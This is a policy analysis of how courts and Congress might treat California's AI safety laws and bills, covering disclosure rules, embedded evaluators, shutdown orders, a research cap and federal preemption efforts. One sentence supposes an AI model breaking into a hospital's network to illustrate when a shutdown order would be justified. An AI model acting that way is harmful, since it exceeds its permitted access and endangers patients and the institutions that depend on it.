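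California has a strong legal case when it regulates what OpenAI does in San Francisco or bans the sale of untested models in the state. Its case is much weaker if it limits Microsoft's internal research in Washington state. Under the balancing test, a company would argue that a research cap costs billions nationwide and does little for Californians if a laboratory in Texas or China builds the same system anyway. The state could reply that most of the leading laboratories are in California, so slowing them would still reduce the danger to Californians. Judges dislike weighing things that are so hard to compare, which usually helps the state.

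### When can the state make a company publish its risks?

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak, companies included. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what a speaker must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
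- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most disclosure laws pass.

The outcome depends largely on which legal test the judge applies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has made it harder for the state to get the one that is easiest for it to pass. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but it suggested that the state could require them to disclose their existing policies.

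The same year, it blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because the companies had to "opine on" harmful content. The judges blocked the requirement even though the reports would be kept confidential. But they added that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable, since they objected to the state asking about children's exposure to speech it disliked.

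SB 53's safety frameworks resemble the existing policies that the court was willing to let a state demand, although SB 53 also requires companies to have a policy in the first place. Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to challenge because they require a judgement. The Ninth Circuit has rejected compelled cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about the dangers of AI. California's best reply is that the assessments cover what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, and that each company states its own conclusion.

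The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling on climate reports weakens that reply. In November 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A judge who made the same distinction could uphold SB 53's incident reports but block its published risk summaries.

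### The training-data case

The most important pending case for SB 53 concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, destroyed the value of its trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for central California denied xAI a preliminary injunction against the state's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. According to extracts in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and so applied the *Central Hudson* test. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would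 eventually win, but did not think it likely. He also thought the law was probably clear enough, because it lists twelve topics the summaries must cover.

xAI had tried to prove that California wanted to influence what its models said, quoting a complaint about biased data from the legislature's analysis of the bill. Bernal answered that the words came from a union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Advocates should still expect company lawyers to search their letters for evidence of a motive the Constitution forbids.

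xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. A broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, told the publication that the courts would probably favour California.

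Even a victory for the state might not fully protect SB 53. Bernal's reasoning depends on the disclosed information helping people choose a product, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never bought access to it. California could point out that hospitals and banks want to know whether a supplier's model is dangerous, but information about catastrophic risk is less closely tied to a sale than information about training data.

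### Could existing federal law get in the way?

Without a federal statute on frontier AI safety, companies challenging California's rules would have to find a conflict with federal laws written for other purposes. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants because the state had acted for economic reasons. That was a much harder case for California, since federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government and no statute does the same for AI safety.

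Export controls could complicate AB 1. Under federal rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. An embedded evaluator who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident might therefore need a federal licence. The state could assign someone else, so a licence requirement would narrow the pool of evaluators without defeating the law.

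A research cap would conflict more directly with federal power if the government wanted the research done. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. If the Pentagon used it to order a model whose development exceeded SB 27's limits, California probably couldn't enforce them on that work. An exemption for federal contracts would avoid the conflict, but if it were badly written, companies could use it to keep building models that exceed the limits.

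The president's foreign policy can also displace state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. There is no comparable agreement on AI. If the president agreed with China to limit AI development, companies could argue that a stricter state limit undermined the agreement.

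### Why the president cannot cancel a state law

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, did not override any state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not a president's policy preferences. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to bind the public, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills by executive order. Trump's order could only direct federal officials to use powers they already had.

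Federal agencies face the same problem, because they can displace state law only within the authority that Congress has given them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement cannot settle the dispute, because a judge would still have to accept the commission's theory. Colorado had also already repealed the law that the proposal used as its main example, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

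The order's main legal weapon is the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which exists only to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general launched it on 9 January 2026. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes its mandate as covering interference with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal law, and any other theory the attorney general thinks appropriate. Its lawyers can bring a case, join one that a company has started, or send a judge the government's views. They cannot suspend a law themselves. (In November the department created a separate task force to police the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported.)

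Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that the department would find it harder to sue without a company also suing. The record so far fits his view. The department has joined one suit against a state AI law and supported another, both filed by xAI, but does not appear to have filed one of its own.

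### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as lending and hiring. xAI sued in federal district court in Colorado on 9 April 2026, claiming that the act violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

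Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law removes many of the disputed provisions and may leave the court with little or nothing to decide, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the litigation was still open in October.

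Jung counted Colorado as a win for the Task Force. The win was political, since the administration got much of what it wanted but no judge decided whether the act was constitutional. But Colorado was an easy target because its governor had supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. California's leaders are campaigning for stricter rules and would be much less likely to retreat. The equal protection argument would not help against SB 53 either, because that law does not address discrimination.

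The Minnesota case concerned a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban on First Amendment grounds in Minnesota's federal district court on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not assess whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed. Because the delay counted against xAI, a company that objects to a California law will probably sue soon after the governor signs it.

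### Which duties are safest?

The table ranks the main duties from least to most exposed. The grades are judgements based on the cases above and a few discussed below, and they assume a carefully written law.

| Duty | Most serious attack | State's best reply | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to the state | Compelled speech | These are facts about the company's own product | Low |
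| Publishing a safety framework | Compelled speech | The company describes its own policies | Fairly low |
| Publishing risk assessments | Compelled speech on a disputed subject | The assessment covers what a model can do, not its opinions | Moderate |
| Admitting an embedded evaluator | Taking of property; unreasonable search | The state may inspect dangerous businesses | Moderate |
| Obeying a shutdown order | No fair hearing; restraint on speech | The danger is imminent and a hearing follows quickly | Moderate, but high without a prompt hearing |
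| Limiting computing power | Dormant Commerce Clause; federal defence needs | The state is regulating businesses within its borders | Moderate for Californian companies, high for others |

Requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators, unlike requiring them to publish reports, could be challenged as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. AB 1's evaluators would stay much longer. But the Court distinguished the organisers' access from government health and safety inspections, which are far closer to what AB 1 proposes. The state's legal position would be stronger still if it made access a condition of selling powerful models in California, limited evaluators to what they need for safety, and let companies challenge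 excessive demands before a neutral official.

Procedure matters most when a court reviews a shutdown order. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt dangerous mining immediately, because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A company might also argue that its model's answers are speech, which a shutdown would suppress. That argument would be stronger if the order responded to a chatbot's political statements than if it responded to a model breaking into a hospital's network.

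SB 27's research cap is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than SB 53's risk summaries, because it limits how many chips a company uses for research, regardless of the research's content. So it is only partly true that stronger duties are easier to attack. The cap is vulnerable mainly because it would give rich companies a reason to try every available argument. It would also make irreparable harm easier to prove, since no court could restore the lead a laboratory lost by obeying an unconstitutional limit for a year.

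In the earlier comparison with Congress, a California law had a 60 per cent chance of surviving both the courts and Congress. If a research cap had only a 40 per cent chance, one more advocate in California would remove about 0.032 per cent of total risk instead of 0.047 per cent. That is still more than the 0.023 per cent estimated for Congress after the midterms. If companies also moved enough research out of California to cut the cap's coverage to half of frontier development, the figure would fall to about 0.020 per cent, and Congress would be slightly better. A cap could still be worth the legal risk if it prevented much more than the 30 per cent of harm assumed for an ordinary strong law.

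### What a loss would cost

A Ninth Circuit decision binds federal courts in nine western states, including Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based. Judges in New York and Illinois could still disagree, but companies there would reuse the arguments that won. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute may create a precedent that makes better statutes harder to defend.

Advocates should keep SB 27 separate from AB 1, so that a judge who blocks the research cap does not also have to consider the evaluators. Each bill also needs a severability clause, an instruction to courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. With such a clause, a court could exempt Microsoft's research in Washington state and still enforce the cap against OpenAI. Any public reports a bill requires should cover test results and incidents before opinions about risk.

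Speed also affects which legal risks are worth taking. AB 2013 stayed in force during the first eleven months of xAI's challenge because the company lost its request for an injunction. If California won the same early ruling on SB 27, the cap could bind companies through most of the period that worries Jurkovic, even if the state eventually lost the case. If the state lost the early ruling, a victory on appeal a year later might come too late to matter. The state's lawyers should prepare their evidence, including records of the Hugging Face attack and expert testimony on why a delay would protect Californians, while the legislature is still writing the bill.

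## Does California provoke Congress to override the states?

Congress can override a California law even if the law survives every court challenge. Some critics claim that stronger California laws make Congress more likely to impose a federal ceiling, and that the ceiling leaves the country with less protection than if California had held back. California did not provoke the override if Congress would have overridden the states anyway, and the public loses little if Congress replaces a California law with an equally strong federal one.

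The rival claim, a strong form of the leverage theory, is that Congress would pass nothing without pressure from the states. At a House hearing in September 2025, Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, described a weaker version in which states try out different rules and the results "bubble up" to Congress (transcript in House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025).

Each claim could be true of different laws. A disclosure law might push Congress towards a national standard, while a limit on AI research might push it towards a ban.

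### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, added a moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or systems, with some exceptions. Guthrie said Congress needed to resolve a patchwork of state rules. Lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). At a hearing that month, Republicans also attacked Europe's AI Act and stressed competition with China (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). The House passed the tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214.

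Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act, gave a different reason. He blamed state legislatures for the failure of a federal privacy bill in 2024. They feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks", he said in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, and he wanted to prevent the same thing with AI. He also hoped to replace the moratorium with a federal framework in "months, not years", according to NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*.

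In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas argued that state regulation would slow the market's growth, and he tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. State attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise failed. He had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support because she feared it would undermine state laws that protected children and musicians.

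California became a much more prominent target in September, as SB 53 neared its final votes. In *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that the White House saw the bill as "another reason" to block state regulation. Six days later, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the federal government did not want California setting AI rules for the nation, and Cruz suggested that a ten-year moratorium was still possible, according to Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* reports that Krishnan gave the race with China as his reason.

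The hearing where Raskin spoke was subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Its chairman, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, called his home state "part of the problem". Kevin Kiley, another California Republican, wanted a federal framework to stop the state from driving national AI policy. But he found "some decent ideas" in SB 53, including incident reports and transparency about safety protocols.

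In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put a new ban into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Trump supported him on social media, complaining about 50 state regimes and "Woke AI" and warning that China would "easily catch us" (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). People familiar with the talks gave a narrower motive, saying that Scalise and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wanted to stave off regulation in New York and California (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

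### The executive order and the March recommendations

While Congress was debating the defence bill, someone leaked a draft executive order dated 19 November. The draft called SB 53 "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. It also accused such laws' supporters of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

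The order Trump signed on 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention SB 53. It gives three reasons for acting against the states: 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for startups; some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate beyond their borders. The only state law it names is Colorado's law against discrimination by AI.

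Besides creating the Justice Department's task force, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list onerous state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose access to some remaining federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider whether to require states to promise not to enforce their AI laws in order to receive grants. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider whether to preempt conflicting state laws with a federal disclosure standard for AI models.

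Removing SB 53's name therefore changed less than it seemed to. The Commerce Department still had to look for laws that unconstitutionally require developers to disclose information, and a federal disclosure standard would cover much the same subject as SB 53. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest-hit state because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

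The order also told Trump's advisers to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave in place lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. CSIS describes their goal as a light national framework that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, including future ones.

Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, in June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials pressed lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee in April to change Republican-led bills, and that some sources thought the pressure inappropriate. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, and in July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. They argued for federal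 rules because state laws form a patchwork and AI risks cross state lines. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals.

Over those 14 months, the proposals changed in two ways that matter for California.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI models or systems | None |
| White House plan, December 2025 to March 2026 | "Cumbersome" laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or government use | A light national framework |
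| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models | Safety frameworks and outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports | Audits and a power to suspend models |

The federal duties became stronger, as the pressure claim predicts, which is good news for safety organisations. But the preemption also became more tightly focused on frontier safety laws, the kind that California pioneered. Safety organisations could therefore lose allies who fought the moratorium to protect other state laws.

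### Did California cause these attempts?

SB 53 cannot have caused the moratorium, because in May 2025 it did not yet contain its main duties on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, may have contributed. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* says the moratorium's wording seemed aimed at Colorado's law and at safety proposals like SB 1047. If so, SB 1047 helped provoke Congress into trying to block similar bills, even though it never became law.

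Supporters of preemption have usually blamed several states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute blamed California, Colorado, Illinois and New York, which he said accounted for almost a quarter of the more than 1,000 AI bills before the states (*Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*). Colorado's own Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Even without California, Congress could still have objected to Colorado's law and hundreds of other bills.

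Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the December order followed months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz against state laws across the country. Some of these companies would probably have lobbied for preemption whatever California did, because a federal ban on state rules would save them money in every state.

SB 53 gave preemption's supporters a better argument in autumn 2025. The Semafor report, the leaked draft and the account of Scalise's motives are evidence of that, but none of them shows that SB 53 won any votes for preemption. The House passed the moratorium before SB 53 regulated developers, while the attempt in the defence bill, made after Newsom signed SB 53, did not get that far. The two attempts differed in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a mild California law makes Congress more likely to override the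 states.

The White House's decision to drop SB 53 from the order could mean that mild laws are safer, or its lawyers may have preferred to cite Colorado's law, which suited Trump's complaint about ideological bias. In an interview the day after the signing, Sacks defended the order by complaining of "50 different states running in 50 different directions", and a Bloomberg Government headline read *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

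The evidence that state laws put useful pressure on Congress is somewhat better. Obernolte voted for a moratorium with no federal duties in May 2025, and a year later he offered audits in exchange for preemption. CSIS finds that state laws are an inspiration for a possible federal bill. The moratorium's failure also showed that preemption alone could not pass. Issa conceded at the September hearing that preempting the states without a federal solution "would not be well received". But the proposals also became stronger after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and that might have persuaded Congress to consider audits even if no state had acted.

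### Why SB 27 could be different

All of this evidence concerns laws that were mild or never took effect. It says little about a law as strong as SB 27.

Trump, Krishnan and Issa all warned that state rules could make America lose its lead over China, but it was hard to explain how publishing a safety framework would do that. That argument would be easy to make against SB 27, which is meant to slow leading American laboratories and would not bind Chinese ones. A senator who dismissed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws in 2025 could still vote to override a research cap for reasons of national security.

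The companies would also be more united over a research cap, since few of them would have a reason to defend one in Washington. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that Meta called it "a positive step" after Newsom signed it.

Advocates also cannot count on the coalition that beat the moratorium. Many of its Republican members were defending their own states' power to protect children, consumers and artists. Congress can now leave those protections in place and override only state limits on AI development. The White House's exemptions are already a step in that direction.

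California's Democrats may not defend SB 27 either. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said at the September hearing that preemption was "problematic" while Congress had nothing to replace state laws with. But she reminded colleagues that she had criticised SB 1047 for overreaching on national security.

The midterms considerably reduce the danger of an override, because from January Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass one. The most likely route is now a compromise like the FRONTIER Act, in which Democrats accept some preemption in exchange for federal duties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks they could bring a federal standard. A strong California law would make companies willing to concede more for such a deal. It would also give them a specific demand, a clause forbidding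 states to limit the pace of development.

### Privacy and car emissions

Two earlier conflicts between California and Congress ended in opposite ways.

In July 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, with both votes against coming from California Democrats. The bill would have overridden most of California's privacy law. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their state law, and she never brought it to a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the relevant Senate committee, also opposed it because she thought its enforcement was too weak. California kept its law, but people in states without one did not get the protections the bill offered.

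Congress tried again in 2024 and failed again, which is the outcome Obernolte feared for AI. This is evidence that a popular California law can block a federal ceiling, but also a federal floor. The case is reassuring about SB 53, which has few opponents among California's Democrats, but less so about SB 27, because Pelosi, who protected her state's privacy law, opposed SB 1047.

The car case fits the provocation claim much better. Federal law lets California set stricter emission standards for vehicles if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, and other states may then copy them. California used this power to require that all new cars sold from 2035 be electric, plug-in hybrid or hydrogen-powered, and around a dozen states adopted its plan. In May 2025 Congress voted to revoke the waiver for this rule and two others for trucks. In the House, 35 Democrats joined the Republicans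 in voting to revoke the car waiver. Trump signed the resolutions in June, and California sued.

Like SB 27, the car rule was strict, it would have changed a product sold across the country, and critics could say that Californians were choosing for everyone else. Congress overrode it without putting a federal rule in its place. But overriding it was unusually easy, because California needed federal permission for its car rules, and Republicans withdrew that permission through a procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. California needs no permission to regulate AI companies, and an ordinary bill to override its AI laws would need 60 votes.

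### How much risk of an override is worth taking?

A stronger law can be worth passing even if it makes an override more likely, because it also protects more people if it survives. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of federal law, that existing state laws remove 2 per cent of catastrophic risk. Suppose also that Congress has a 20 per cent chance of overriding them and putting nothing in their place. Their expected value is then 1.6 per cent. A campaign that raises the value of state law to *x* is worthwhile as long as the new chance of an override, *r*, satisfies

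$$(1-r) \times x > 1.6\%$$

The table shows how high *r* could go for three campaigns. The inputs are guesses.

| Campaign | Value of state law without an override (*x*) | Highest acceptable chance of an override |
|---|---|---|
| A small improvement that is certain to pass | 2.5% | 36% |
| A strong law with a 30 per cent chance of passing | 4.4% | 64% |
| A strong law that is certain to pass | 10% | 84% |

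The danger of provoking Congress is therefore the best argument against laws that annoy it without protecting people much. Holding back a law that would remove a large share of the risk would be the better choice only if the law raised the chance of an override enormously. The calculation also leaves out timing. If a strong law took effect in May 2027 and Congress overrode it a year later, the law would still have covered most of the period that worries Jurkovic.

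But an override could do more damage than the example allows. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, warned at the September hearing that if Congress preempts state requirements without further explanation, courts may also throw out common-law claims such as negligence. People hurt by an AI model could then lose their right to sue. Depending on the law's wording, Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI might also be at risk. The Great American AI Act would have preserved common-law claims, but a more hostile bill might not.

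A temporary override may also last much longer than its sponsors promise. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

### Making a California law harder to override

SB 53 reduced the political danger by covering very few companies. Opponents of state rules often cite the burden on startups, as in the December order. At the September hearing, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said that changing a privacy policy could cost a small company $6,000. That argument is weak against a law whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Frazier called SB 53 the "least bad" approach to regulating AI development that he had seen and praised its whistleblower protections, though he still thought the subject belonged to the national government. Narrow coverage also lets a small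 laboratory with a dangerous model escape most of the duties, a gap that AB 1's spending test would reduce.

Another approach is to let companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rule. SB 53 does this only for incident reports. OpenAI welcomed the act as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". A federal standard can count as equivalent even if it doesn't require companies to send reports to California. If the state accepted such a standard and federal officials then ignored a serious incident, California might never hear about it. Any similar clause in AB 1 should require companies to send the state a copy of every report.

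The same approach would be harder to use for SB 27, because there is no federal limit on the pace of AI research for the state to accept. The bill could instead provide that the state cap lapses once a comparable federal limit takes effect, which would let supporters argue that California was acting only until Congress did. The cap could also expire after two or three years, which would answer the complaint that state experiments never end. But companies could then wait for it to expire, and on a longer timeline the cap might lapse just before it was needed.

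Advocates can also offer to support a federal floor, as Newsom has. They would concede nothing in substance, but they may lose the deal because a floor does not give companies the single rulebook they want. Advocates who refuse any ceiling may have to do without federal audits.

A better offer would be a ceiling that covers only the subjects on which federal law sets a strong duty and takes effect only when companies must obey that duty. Congress could then preempt state audit rules once federal auditors were at work, while leaving SB 27 alone. Advocates would give up California's power to improve the audits later, which would hurt if a future administration stopped enforcing the federal audit rules.

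California's leaders could lower the risk of a federal override, while giving up almost nothing, by changing how they talk about their laws. Thierer complained that Newsom kept signing AI bills that "explicitly aim to have nationwide effects". In November 2026 Newsom called his new proposals "a template for how we should be doing it federally" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Such language helps recruit other states, but it also supports the charge that California is trying to govern the country. Becerra could defend the same bills by pointing to the laboratories in San Francisco and the Californians who live near them.
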